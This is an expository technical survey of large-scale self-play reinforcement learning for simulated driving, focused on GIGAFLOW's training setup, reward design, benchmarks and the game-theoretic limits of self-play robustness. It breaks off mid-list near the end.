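# Large-scale self-play for driving: robustness without a trained adversary, and compatibility with human drivers

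## Self-play driving and training against an adversary

In self-play driving, one neural network learns to drive by controlling every vehicle in a traffic simulator and learning from the experience of all of them. The idea comes from board games, where programs for chess and Go became stronger than any human by playing against themselves. Its best-known application to traffic is GIGAFLOW, a simulator and training system from Apple. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner et al., 2025) reported that a network trained this way over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, without human driving data, beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks.

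No vehicle in that simulator earned a reward for making another one crash. This is the main difference from adversarial training, an older method for making driving robust, in which a second learner earns a reward whenever the driver fails.

### Reinforcement learning for driving

Both methods are forms of reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from a numerical score. At each short time step $t$ in the simulator, the driver receives an observation that includes its own speed and heading, the shape of the road, its destination, and the positions and speeds of nearby road users. It responds with an action, such as a change in acceleration or steering. The simulator then moves everything forward and gives the driver a reward $r_t$.

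The reward can be very simple. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) gave their drivers +1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. GIGAFLOW's reward has more terms, and their weights vary between drivers.

The policy, written $\pi_\theta$, is the function that turns an observation into an action, or more exactly into a probability for each possible action. Here it is a neural network, and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights. Training looks for weights that make the expected return as large as possible, where the return is the sum of all future rewards with distant ones marked down:

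$$J(\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the chance events in the simulation, $T$ is the last step, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

GIGAFLOW and the self-play drivers that followed it adjust $\theta$ by Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an update rule from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). PPO alternates between running the current policy for a fixed number of steps in many parallel simulations and updating it. A second network, the critic, estimates the expected return from each situation. An action's advantage, $\hat A_t$, is how much better the result was than the critic estimated. The update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with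 a negative one less likely.

The danger is overshooting. The algorithm goes over the same batch of experience several times, and if nothing holds it back the policy can change so much that the batch no longer describes how it drives. PPO therefore tracks the ratio $\rho_t$ between the new and the old probability of each action, and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right]$$

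with $\epsilon$ typically at 0.2. Suppose an action turned out well and the update has already made it 1.2 times as likely as before. Beyond that point the clipped term stops growing, so there is nothing to gain from pushing further. If the action turned out badly and has nonetheless become more likely, the minimum picks the unclipped term, and the full pressure to undo the change remains. On seven simulated robot tasks, with 0 for a random policy and 1 for the best result, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no restraint at all.

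PPO treats other drivers as just another part of the learner's environment. The difference between self-play and adversarial training is therefore which drivers are in that environment and what they are rewarded for.

### One network for all drivers

A single network can drive every car because it receives a different observation for each one. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook overview, describes how this works in a symmetric two-player game, where player 2 uses player 1's policy after a function has swapped the two players' places in the description of the game. Driving simulators get the same effect by expressing all positions relative to the vehicle that is about to act. The network therefore receives different observations for a car coming from the south and a car coming from the east, and the two cars may well act differently. In GIGAFLOW, the observation also includes the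 vehicle's size and its own reward weights (reward conditioning), so the same network can control both a cautious truck and a hurried cyclist.

As the network improves, all the traffic around it improves too. Early in training, the vehicles steer more or less at random and soon crash or leave the road, so few reach a contested junction. Once the network can hold a lane, every vehicle does so, and they start to arrive at junctions at speed and at the same time. The network then has to learn to merge and give way. In their paper on *TerraZero*, a self-play system from the company Applied Intuition, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) describe this as an automatic curriculum, in which nobody has to design the harder exercises.

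The analogy with chess is imperfect, though, because a stronger chess opponent is only harder to beat, while a better driver also brakes in time when someone else makes a mistake. Improvement alone makes interactions busier and longer, but it does not obviously produce clumsy or hostile ones. Copies may also adapt too closely to each other. Wu and colleagues warn of "degenerate, perfectly symmetric equilibria" and, partly for this reason, mix hand-programmed road users into their training traffic.

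### The two objectives

Adversarial training in its present form goes back to *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* by Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017). They trained a protagonist policy with reward $r$ and an adversary policy with reward $-r$, alternating which one learned while the other stayed fixed. The adversary applied forces to simulated robots, for instance to the foot of a one-legged hopper. On four of the five tasks, the protagonists did better on average over 50 training runs than conventionally trained policies, even when tested without an adversary.

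Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, write the same objective for driving:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{\psi}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{\phi,\ \phi'\sim G_\psi(\cdot\mid\phi)}\left[J(\pi_\theta,\phi')\right]$$

Here $\phi$ is an ordinary traffic scene. $G_\psi$ is the adversary, a generator with weights $\psi$ that turns $\phi$ into a more dangerous scene $\phi'$ by giving nearby vehicles new trajectories. $J(\pi_\theta,\phi')$ is the driver's return in that scene. The inner minimization is a search for traffic in which the current driver does worst, and the outer maximization is a search for a driver that does as well as possible in such traffic.

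Pinto and colleagues noted that an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the protagonist from succeeding, and in traffic a car that swerves out of a blind spot is enough. As Mei and colleagues explain, the return in such a scene is a large penalty whatever the driver does. All actions then look equally bad, the learning signal disappears, and the driver gradually becomes too cautious. Someone therefore has to decide which attacks are fair. Mei and colleagues restrict the adversary to scenes that at least one policy could survive. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) instead keeps the adversary close to normal traffic by weighting each trajectory with its probability under a model of ordinary driving.

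Self-play has no inner minimum. For each driver $i$, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi_i}\ \ J_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r_{i,t}\right],\qquad \pi_{-i}=(\pi_\theta,\dots,\pi_\theta)$$

where $r_{i,t}$ is driver $i$'s own reward at step $t$, $\pi_i$ is that driver's policy, and $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of everybody else, who all use the shared network. Driver $i$ uses it too, so any improvement immediately reaches the others. The update pools experience from all vehicles, but it judges an action only by the return of the driver who took it, and not by what it did to traffic as a whole. If training settles, it settles where no single driver could gain by departing from the shared policy while the rest keep to it. Game theorists call such a point a Nash equilibrium.

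The first objective rewards the adversary for a crash. Self-play penalizes both drivers for one, unless either driver's collision penalty is close to zero. Ramming another car then lowers a driver's reward, but taking a gap and leaving the other driver to brake may raise it. Self-play can therefore produce pushy drivers that have no reason to aim for a collision.

### The guarantee from board games

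The record of self-play in games makes it tempting to assume that a driver who has practised against billions of kilometres of its own traffic must be robust. The argument behind that hope goes as follows, with the step at which it breaks:

1. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss, an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent.
2. Suitable self-play algorithms find such a strategy.
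3. Driving has many players, and their interests partly coincide.
4. In games of that kind, an equilibrium strategy need not be safe against opponents from outside the training.

So the guarantee does not carry over, and robustness on the road has to be shown by experiment.

John von Neumann showed in 1928 that equilibrium play is safe in zero-sum games. At equilibrium, the opponent already plays the strategy that is best for them and therefore worst for you, so no other opponent can hurt you more. *Student of Games* (2021) calls this "perfect defence", meaning that the strategy does not lose on average even to an opponent built to beat it. A strategy's exploitability measures how far it falls short of this ideal, as the extra amount it loses on average to its best possible opponent compared with equilibrium play.

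Whether self-play converges to an equilibrium depends on the algorithm and the game. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) states that "principled" algorithms converge in two-player zero-sum games. *Reinforcement Learning* limits the convergence proof to games with perfect information, such as chess, and notes that self-play may cycle without converging when information is hidden. The theorem also concerns exact equilibria, which real networks only approximate. This is why even superhuman Go programs have lost to strange attacks.

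Driving departs from these conditions in several ways. GIGAFLOW puts up to 150 participants on one map, and none of them can observe another's destination. The game is also general-sum rather than zero-sum. When two cars meet at a gap wide enough for one, both do fairly well if either goes first, and both do badly if they collide or wait for each other indefinitely.

Each departure is enough to void the guarantee, as two small examples in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) show. In one, two players each choose *a* or *b*, and both score 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. A learner trained only with copies of itself may settle on *a*, while another settles on *b*. Each gets a perfect score in training, but they score 0 when paired with each other. In traffic, *a* and *b* could be "pass on the left" and "pass on the right",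 and conventions that clash in this way are the main worry about placing self-play drivers among people.

The other example keeps the total payoff constant but adds a third player. Players 1 and 2 can attack each other or attack player 0, who can defend or relax. If 1 and 2 attack each other while 0 relaxes, nobody gains by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if 1 and 2 both attack player 0, player 0 loses $2\beta$, where $\beta$ is the stake in each pairwise contest. MacQueen and Wright call this quantity vulnerability, which they define as the payoff in equilibrium minus the worst payoff that new opponents could inflict. *Securing Equal Share* (2024) also reports failures in experiments on two simple symmetric zero-sum games with more than two players, where none of the self-play variants could consistently secure an equal share in the worst case.

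In games with many players, self-play may lead to a pattern other than a Nash equilibrium, in which the players' choices depend on each other as if a mediator, such as a traffic light, were coordinating them. Learners can acquire this coordination without a mediator, through their shared history in training, and a newcomer who lacks that history cannot take part in it.

MacQueen and Wright prove a bound on vulnerability for one family of multiplayer games, those that nearly break down into stable pairwise contests with a constant total payoff. Driving seems unlikely to belong to this family, since a collision lowers the payoff of both cars.

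Self-play may still work for driving without a theoretical guarantee. Self-play programs have beaten professionals at multiplayer poker, which the two-player theorem does not cover either. But driving could instead resemble Diplomacy, a board game of alliances in which the self-play agent DORA did well against copies of itself and poorly against human-like players.

Adversarial training would in principle restore the guarantee, because it is by construction a two-player zero-sum game. But the guarantee would cover only the attacks available to the adversary, and if those include unavoidable crashes, the worst-case outcome it guarantees is still a crash. In practice, the alternating procedure may also stop well short of equilibrium. For both reasons, drivers trained this way need testing too.

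### The test settings

Most of the evidence comes from a few simulated tests. GIGAFLOW's benchmark results are zero-shot, meaning the policy was not trained on the benchmark used to test it. The tests differ most in what controls the other cars.

| Setting | What the tested policy drives | Who controls the other vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA routes | One car, for several minutes over 1–3 km | Hand-written rules that react and change lanes, plus staged events |
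| nuPlan Val14, reactive | One car, for some seconds and under 100 m | IDM, along the centre of the lane |
| Waymax on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset | One car, for 8 seconds | IDM, along the paths that human drivers took |
| Human replay | One car | Nobody: they repeat recorded human trajectories |
| Self-play test | Every vehicle | The same policy |
| WOSAC | Up to 128 road users, for 8 seconds | The same policy |

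IDM, the Intelligent Driver Model, is a formula for speed alone:

$$\text{acceleration}=a\,\bigl[\,1-(v/v_0)^{4}-(s^{*}/s)^{2}\,\bigr]$$

Here $v$ is the vehicle's speed, $v_0$ its desired speed, $a$ its maximum acceleration, $s$ the gap to the vehicle ahead, and $s^{*}$ the safety margin; the exponent 4 is the usual choice. On an empty road at half the desired speed, the car accelerates at about 94% of its maximum. As the gap shrinks towards $s^{*}$, the last term grows until the car brakes. An IDM car reacts to whatever is in front of it but does not negotiate, because the formula has no term for a driver edging in from the side or waiting to be let through.

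CARLA is an open-source driving simulator. Its benchmark routes include staged emergencies modelled on a US typology of pre-crash situations, such as a pedestrian who darts into the road. The score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions, and the penalty for running a red light is nearly as large as the penalty for hitting a car.

The nuPlan benchmark builds its scenes from recorded driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Val14 covers 14 common scenario types and has 1,118 scenes in GIGAFLOW's evaluation. Other vehicles start where the real ones were, and IDM then controls them, while pedestrians walk their recorded paths without reacting. The score, from 0 to 100, covers at-fault collisions, progress, comfort, speed limits and staying on the road, but ignores red lights. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, a planner that just follows the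 recorded human trajectory scores 82, against 92 for a good rule-based planner, presumably because the cars around it no longer do what they did when the human drove.

Waymax, a simulator from Waymo, recreates the setting of short recordings made by instrumented vehicles in several US cities. Its validation set has 44,097 recordings. It measures collisions, departures from the road and progress separately. Both Waymax and nuPlan take their scenes from human traffic but use a formula to set the speeds of the surrounding cars.

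Human replay keeps the real timing of human drivers but not their reactions. A replayed car will hit the tested car from behind if the tested car is slower than the human it replaced. Cornelisse and colleagues therefore count all collisions and, separately, at-fault collisions, which the tested driver caused. Replay can also make the tested driver look safer than it is. Replayed drivers cannot be startled or held up, so cutting in front of one carries no penalty as long as the cars do not touch.

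The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge (WOSAC) instead measures how closely simulated traffic resembles real traffic. The policy receives the first 1.1 seconds of a recorded scene and must continue it for all road users, though GIGAFLOW's entry used a simple rule for pedestrians. The score depends on how probable the recorded behaviour is, given the range of continuations the policy produces. It rewards human-like driving rather than safe driving, so an ideal entry would collide or leave the road where the real drivers did.

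## How GIGAFLOW trains its drivers

GIGAFLOW repeats one training cycle roughly 3,000 times, judging by its published settings. In each cycle, the current network drives every road user in tens of thousands of simulated worlds for 128 steps, or 38 seconds of traffic. The system then uses the critic's estimates to identify which actions turned out better or worse than expected. It discards the experience that offers little to learn from and uses PPO to update the network on the rest. The slightly improved network then drives every road user in the next cycle.

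### Worlds, starts and goals

The simulator runs 38,400 worlds in parallel, 4,800 on each of eight graphics processors (GPUs). Each world holds 1 to 150 road users, for a total of nearly three million drivers at any moment.

The roads come from eight CARLA maps with 4 to 40 km of lanes each, 136 km in total. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues rescaled, sheared and mirrored the maps into 128 variants to keep the network from memorising the roads. Mirroring presumably also lets the network practise driving on the left, which it needs for nuPlan's scenes from Singapore.

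The simulator fills a world by picking a random position, heading and size for each vehicle, and tries again if the vehicle would be off the road or overlap another one. The heading need not match the lane, so some drivers have to turn around before setting off. Sizes range from 0.8 by 0.8 metres, the footprint of a pedestrian, to 7 by 3 metres. The simulator treats pedestrians and cyclists as very small vehicles that move by the same equations as trucks.

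Each driver gets a destination and up to three waypoints on the way. The first point can be anywhere on the map. Each later point lies 20 to 200 metres from the one before, on a lane that points in a similar direction, so that the sequence resembles a real route. Encounters are unscripted and happen because many drivers with unrelated routes share a few kilometres of road.

Traffic lights are random too. Each light's timing is independent of the others at the junction, so crossing roads can have green at the same time, and a driver that went on green without checking for cross traffic would soon crash. In a fifth of episodes, there are no working lights.

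GIGAFLOW's physics is much simpler than CARLA's. The simulator detects collisions but does not compute what happens to the cars afterwards. It also treats the world as flat, with a correction for overpasses. Each step lasts 0.3 seconds, so a car at 72 km/h moves 6 metres per step, and two cars could pass through each other between steps. To detect such collisions, the simulator checks whether the lines along which each vehicle's corners moved cross the other vehicle.

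*CaRL* (2025), a paper on a rival way of training driving policies, warns that an approximate simulator may be easier to master than the original, so it is important to test in the original benchmark. GIGAFLOW's developers ran such tests. They also found that once crashes became rare, bugs caused a large share of the remaining ones. For instance, some maps had gaps of less than a millimetre between neighbouring lanes, and the simulator counted a wheel over such a gap as leaving the road. The simulator now tolerates gaps of up to 15 cm.

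### What a driver can and cannot observe

At every step, each driver receives a list of numbers that describes the scene from its own position:

- **Its own vehicle:** speed, steering angle, acceleration, size, response to throttle and steering, and its offset and angle relative to the lane.
- **Lane points:** up to 80 points, spaced 40 metres apart along the lanes within 200 metres. Each comes with the lane's width and direction and the driving distance from there to the next goal.
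- **Road edges:** the 80 nearest points along the edge of the drivable area, about one metre apart.
- **Signals:** nearby stop lines and the state of the traffic lights.
- **Other road users:** position, heading, velocity and size of the 20 nearest within 200 metres.

The driver also receives its own goals and reward weights. Each lane point comes with the remaining distance, so a driver can find its way by following the points at which that distance shrinks. GIGAFLOW computes these distances before training with a standard shortest-path algorithm. During training, it hides a random half of the lane points and 40% of the edge points from each driver, which saves memory and imitates imperfect sensors.

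A driver cannot observe other drivers' goals, accelerations or reward weights. It also has no memory, because the network receives only the current snapshot, so it cannot tell that a car is braking by comparing its speed at two moments. A car approaching a junction at 30 km/h looks the same whether its driver is about to stop, turn or run the red light. The network can at best choose an action that works well on average across all the drivers who might be in that car.

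In other respects, the observation gives drivers more information than they would have on a real road. They can still see a cyclist behind a parked truck if the cyclist is among the 20 nearest road users. GIGAFLOW approximates blocked views only through this limit. Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pictura*, object that no on-board sensor can measure hidden road users or the exact velocities of others. Their system copies the design of GIGAFLOW's world but trains its drivers on rendered camera images.

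### From action to movement

A driver chooses among 12 actions, each of which combines a forward and a sideways jerk. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, in metres per second cubed:

$$\{-15,\,-4,\,0,\,4\}\times\{-4,\,0,\,4\}$$

On a vehicle with average controls, one step of the hardest braking lowers the acceleration by 4.5 m/s², and a second step reaches the braking limit of 5 m/s². Full braking from a steady speed therefore takes about half a second to build up. Acceleration builds more gradually, by 1.2 m/s² per step up to a limit of about 2.5 m/s². When a step would carry the acceleration or the speed past zero, the simulator sets it to exactly zero. Otherwise, a driver with such coarse controls would find it hard to stand still or hold a constant speed.

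The simulator turns these accelerations into movement with a bicycle model, which treats every vehicle as if it had one front wheel and one rear wheel:

1. The speed and the sideways acceleration determine how tight the curve is. Its radius is $v^2/a_{\text{lat}}$, so a sideways acceleration of 2 m/s² gives a 50-metre radius at 36 km/h and a 200-metre radius at 72 km/h.
2. The radius and the distance between the wheels determine the steering angle.
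3. If the angle exceeds about 32 degrees, or the wheel would have to turn too quickly, the simulator limits it and recalculates the curve.
4. The vehicle moves along that curve for 0.3 seconds.

The distance between the front and rear wheels is always 60% of the vehicle's length, so longer vehicles need more room to turn. The minimum turning radius works out to about 4.4 metres for a 4.5-metre car and 6.9 metres for a 7-metre truck. The network learned to account for this. In one of Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' tests, a compact vehicle made a U-turn where a larger one made a three-point turn.

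### The reward

The reward at each step is the sum of ten terms. In the table, $\alpha$ is the weight of the term in that row, $\theta$ is the angle between vehicle and lane, $v$ is the speed in metres per second, $x$ is the offset from the lane centre, $b$ is the driver's preferred offset, and $\Delta t$ is the step length of 0.3 seconds. Most weights differ from driver to driver, and the last column gives the largest value in training.

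| Term | Reward at each step where it applies | Largest $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal | $+1$ (at the final destination, only below 3 m/s) | None |
| Collision | $-(\alpha+0.1\lvert v\rvert)$ | 3 |
| Leaving the road | $-\alpha$ | 3 |
| Crossing a stop line on red | $-\alpha$ | 1 |
| Discomfort | $-\alpha$ each for forward acceleration above 3 m/s², sideways acceleration above 3 m/s², and jerk above 5 m/s³ | 0.1 |
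| Lane direction | $\alpha\Delta t\,[\min(\cos\theta,0)+\beta\min(v\cos\theta,0)+0.0025(1-\lvert\theta\rvert/\tfrac{\pi}{2})]$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1 | 0.025 |
| Lane centre | $-\alpha\Delta t\,[\lvert x-b\rvert-0.05\,e^{0.5-\lvert x-b\rvert}]$, without the first $\lvert x-b\rvert$ if $\theta$ is 60° or more | 0.0075 |
| Forward progress | $+\alpha\Delta t\,\max(\cos\theta,0)$ above 2.5 m/s | 0.0025 (fixed) |
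| Reversing | $-\alpha\Delta t$ | 0.0075 |
| Time | $-\alpha\Delta t$, except when standing still | 0.000025 (fixed) |

The reward terms differ greatly in size. A driver needs more than six minutes of uninterrupted forward driving to earn one point from the progress term, while reaching a goal earns one point at once. Still, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that the progress term sped up early training and helped drivers avoid gridlock. The lane-direction term can also be large. A driver going against traffic at 36 km/h loses about 0.28 points a second with the highest weights and almost nothing with the lowest.

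Part of the collision penalty applies to every driver and grows with speed. Even at $\alpha=0$, a driver loses one point for a crash at 36 km/h, as much as it earns for reaching a goal, but only about 0.14 points for a crash at walking pace. Drivers who push forward slowly in dense traffic therefore have the least to lose from a collision.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call this reward function "minimalistic". It has ten terms, more than the simple reward of Cornelisse and colleagues, but none for right of way, taking turns or keeping a distance. If GIGAFLOW's drivers give way to each other, they do so because crashing and getting stuck lower their reward.

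It is unclear whether GIGAFLOW penalises its drivers for running stop signs during training. The main text of the paper lists "penalties for running red lights or stop signs", but the appendix describes the stop-line term as a penalty for crossing a stop line at a red light. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, found this contradiction when they tried to rebuild the system and could not resolve it. They left the penalty out, mainly because their map does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs. GIGAFLOW's driver ran almost no stop signs on the CARLA routes, which is easier to explain if the training did penalise it. The answer affects whether this behaviour can be credited to self-play, since stopping at a sign on an empty road is a human rule that collision avoidance alone gives no reason to follow.

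### How far ahead the drivers plan

GIGAFLOW's discount factor is $\gamma=0.999$, so each step of delay takes 0.1% off the value of a reward. The usual measure of how far ahead such a learner plans is

$$\frac{\Delta t}{1-\gamma}=\frac{0.3\ \text{s}}{0.001}=300\ \text{s}$$

In GIGAFLOW, a reward five minutes away still counts for 37% of an immediate one. With the more common $\gamma=0.99$, a reward would fall to that level at 30 seconds, and reaching a destination two minutes away would count for less than 2%, against 67% in GIGAFLOW. The long horizon visibly affects route choice. When Cusumano-Towner and colleagues placed an obstruction 156 metres ahead of a driver, the driver chose another route.

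Episodes last at most six minutes. When time runs out, the training adds the critic's estimate of all later rewards, as if the drive went on. Otherwise, drivers might become reckless towards the end, because nothing that happened after the cut-off would affect their reward.

Discounting also makes drivers impatient, so red lights in training last at most 10 seconds. If a driver has two points of reward left to collect, waiting 10 seconds reduces their discounted value by about 0.07 points, and waiting a minute reduces it by about 0.36. For roughly a third of drivers, the penalty for running a red light is less than 0.36 points, so long red lights would teach many drivers to run them. In the benchmarks, GIGAFLOW's drivers also waited at much longer red lights. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute this to the drivers' "reactive nature", because a driver without memory cannot track how long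 it has waited.

### The network

The policy (often called the actor) and the critic are separate networks of about three million weights each, with almost the same structure. Many systems let the two share most of their weights, but Cusumano-Towner and colleagues kept them separate because this produced more robust policies.

The main difficulty for such a network is that the number of nearby cars varies and their order in the list means nothing. GIGAFLOW solves this with max pooling. A small network $f$ converts each car's data $z_j$ into a fixed number of features, and the system keeps only the highest value of each feature across all cars:

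$$h_k=\max_j f_k(z_j)$$

Suppose one feature is high for cars that are close and approaching from the left. After pooling, it is high if there is at least one such car, wherever it appears in the list. The network condenses the lane points, road edges and stop lines in the same way. It then passes the pooled results, together with the driver's own state, goals and reward weights, through three layers of 1,024 units each.

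Since the formula works for any number of cars, GIGAFLOW can train with 20 visible road users and use more in testing. But the network processes each car separately through $f$, so it has to reconstruct any relation between two cars, such as a closing gap, from the pooled features. Sisask and colleagues also tried a Transformer, in which every object can influence how the network processes every other one.

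To see what the critic had learned, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues placed a driver at every possible position around a car moving at 36 km/h. The critic gave low values to standing still in front of the car. As the driver's speed rose, the low values moved to the area behind the car, where the driver would run into it. The critic also gave lower values to sharp corners at higher speed. These estimates determine which experience the policy learns from.

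### Advantage filtering

Most driving is uneventful. On a straight road with no one nearby, the critic predicts the return almost perfectly, so every advantage is close to zero and PPO learns almost nothing from the sample. Yet the sample takes as much computing time as one from a near miss.

The learning phase is also the bottleneck. GIGAFLOW's network can make 7.4 million driving decisions a second, but the learning phase processes only about 0.7 million new samples a second, because it performs eight updates a second on 256,000 samples each and goes over the data three times. Dropping uninformative samples therefore saves a lot of time.

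To find them, GIGAFLOW first measures how much each step surprised the critic. If $V_t$ is the critic's estimate at step $t$, the surprise is

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V_{t+1}-V_t$$

and the advantage is a weighted sum of the surprises that follow the action:

$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+(\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2}+\dots,\qquad \lambda=0.95$$

The weights shrink by about 5% a step, so the sum covers mainly the next six seconds. Anything later enters through the critic's estimates. The filter then works as follows in each training cycle:

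1. Find the largest absolute advantage in the new batch, $A_{\max}$.
2. Update a running average of it: $\bar A\leftarrow 0.25\,A_{\max}+0.75\,\bar A$. In the first cycle, $\bar A$ is simply $A_{\max}$.
3. Discard every sample whose absolute advantage is below $0.01\,\bar A$.
4. Run PPO on the remaining samples.

If the biggest surprise is typically a crash worth four points, the filter drops any surprise smaller than 0.04 points. The threshold adjusts automatically when the scale of the rewards changes. The filter keeps both good and bad surprises above the threshold, so the network learns from successful merges as well as collisions.

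On average, the filter removed about 80% of all samples, and over 90% early in training. Training speed rose from 0.53 million to 1.2 million steps a second. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues expected this gain, but not that the drivers would also end up better. In a comparison using about a third of the full computing budget, the version without the filter levelled off at a substantially lower score on one of the CARLA route sets, and in self-play it ran out of time on up to 5% of its goals.

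This comparison may overstate the filter's benefit. If both versions had the same computing time, the slower one, without the filter, trained on less than half as much traffic. Its performance levelled off, which suggests that more time would not have closed the gap, but a comparison with equal experience would have been more convincing. The filter may improve the result because removing uneventful samples gives rare events more weight in each update.

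The time saving also occurs outside driving. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for a real-time strategy game only on the samples with the largest absolute advantages, which halved the time per training cycle.

### Scale, cost and the order of skills

A full training run covers a trillion transitions, where a transition is one step by one driver. This amounts to 1.6 billion km, or 9,500 years, of driving. The run takes just under ten days on eight Nvidia A100 GPUs, a single server's worth. It costs less than $8,000, based on Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' estimate of under $5 per million km.

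The researchers tested the drivers' progress during training at a bottleneck, where an obstruction forces several motorway lanes to merge into one. The same network drives all the cars. The times in the table are calculated from the final speed of 1.2 million steps a second.

| Transitions | Training time | Distance driven | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^8$ | 1.4 minutes | | Cars leave their lanes and crash |
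| $10^9$ | 14 minutes | | Cars drive forward without colliding and sometimes change lanes, but only those on the right get through |
| $5\times10^9$ | 1.2 hours | | Merging appears, but cars in the leftmost lane usually fail |
| $10^{10}$ | 2.3 hours | 3 million km | Cars sometimes merge from the leftmost lane |
| $10^{11}$ | 23 hours | 90 million km | All cars get through reliably |
| $10^{12}$ | 9.6 days | 1.6 billion km | Cars also master the harder test described below |

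In the harder test, road closures force three streams of traffic to merge into one, with no traffic lights. At first, only the cars that turn right succeed. Cars learn left turns across oncoming traffic and U-turns later, and all cars get through reliably only at the end of the training run. The cars thus learn to avoid crashes within minutes but need days to learn to negotiate with several other drivers at once.

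The distances in the table also show that traffic flowed more freely as training progressed. The average speed, including time spent waiting, was about 4 km/h over the first $10^{10}$ transitions, 12 km/h from then until $10^{11}$, and 20 km/h over the rest of the run.

A falling learning rate, as well as added experience, may explain the late gains. GIGAFLOW gradually lowers the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the network, to zero over the run, and smaller adjustments can by themselves make behaviour more consistent. A run planned from the start for $10^{11}$ transitions might therefore do better than the full run did after the same number. Copies of one network drove all the cars in both tests, so the reliable merging at the end was among drivers that had learned together.

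## Where difficult traffic comes from when no driver is trained to cause crashes

Drivers that learn together also learn to stay out of each other's way, and their traffic could become so orderly that they learn nothing more from it. Zhang, Biswas and colleagues raised this objection to ordinary self-play in *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2024). All the drivers share one objective, so their encounters become more repetitive as they improve and learn to cooperate. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a second policy to find the driver's weaknesses.

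GIGAFLOW has no policy trained to cause crashes. Its traffic stays difficult partly because the copies of its driving policy keep improving, as happens automatically in self-play, and partly because the developers randomised the drivers, vehicles and traffic lights and built faults into some of the drivers.

| Source of difficulty | Range in training | Can other drivers observe it? |
|---|---|---|
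| Skill of the copies | One network, updated in every cycle | Only through their movements |
| Goals | A random destination and up to three waypoints | No |
| Reward weights | Ten random values per driver | No |
| Vehicle size | 0.8–7 m long, 0.8–3 m wide | Yes |
| Response to throttle and steering | 80–125% of normal | No |
| Maximum acceleration | 1.7–3.75 m/s² | No |
| Top speed | 48–108 km/h | No |
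| Traffic lights | Random timing, with many lights missing | Yes |
| Spells of blindness to other vehicles | Up to 5% of drivers | No |
| Sudden braking for no reason | Up to 10% of drivers | Only once the car slows down |

### Improving copies

As the copies of the network improve, junctions get busier but the cars make fewer mistakes. Every car runs the same network, so when it learns to stay in its lane, all the cars stop drifting at once. By the end of training, the network gets little practice at handling other drivers' errors.

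*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), which introduces a driving benchmark, trained driving policies by self-play for $10^{11}$ steps, a tenth of GIGAFLOW's run, with either a simple or a more complex reward. The policy with the simple reward had almost no at-fault collisions among copies of itself at any stage of training, but it did worse among IDM cars. The gap was wider for the policy with the complex reward. IDM cars are about as predictable as traffic gets, so the policies had probably adapted too closely to copies of themselves.

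### Hidden goals

A driver's copies would be easy to predict if they were all going to the same place. But each has its own hidden destination, so what driver $i$ can expect from driver $j$ is an average:

$$P(a_j\mid o_i)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,\pi_\theta(a_j\mid o_j,\,g_j,\,\alpha_j)\ \big|\ o_i\right]$$

Here $a_j$ is the other driver's next action, $g_j$ its goals, $\alpha_j$ its reward weights, and $o_j$ the rest of its observation. The average is over everything driver $i$ cannot observe. Both drivers use the same network $\pi_\theta$, but driver $i$ cannot predict $j$'s action from what it would do in $j$'s place, because it does not know $j$'s goals.

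How close a driver must get to a goal also varies, from 2 to 12 metres. A driver with a tight limit may have to reach one particular lane, and will cut across traffic to get there.

This uncertainty would remain even if every driver had the same reward weights and a perfect vehicle.

### Reward conditioning

At the start of each episode, every driver gets its own reward weights, each drawn uniformly from its range, and keeps them until the episode ends. The network receives these weights as part of its input, so it can learn a different best action for each set. If it did not receive them, it would learn the one way of driving that earns the most reward on average, and every car would drive that way.

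Cusumano-Towner and colleagues count 12 such inputs, although their table gives a random range for only ten. To find out which ones matter most, they drew 200 random sets of weights, had the network drive with each of them in scenes from nuPlan, and grouped the resulting trajectories by similarity. They then looked for the input that best predicted which group a trajectory fell into, fixed it, and repeated the search. The six strongest, in order, were:

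1. **The preferred position in the lane.** Drivers that like to keep right choose the left lane, where they are further from the edge of the road.
2. **The required distance to the goal.** Drivers that must get close change lanes to do so.
3. **The weight on staying centred.** Drivers with a high weight stay in their lane even if a lane change would bring them forward faster.
4. **The discomfort penalty.** Drivers with a low penalty take sharper turns.
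5. **The weight on lane direction.** Drivers with a low weight make a U-turn to reach a goal behind them.
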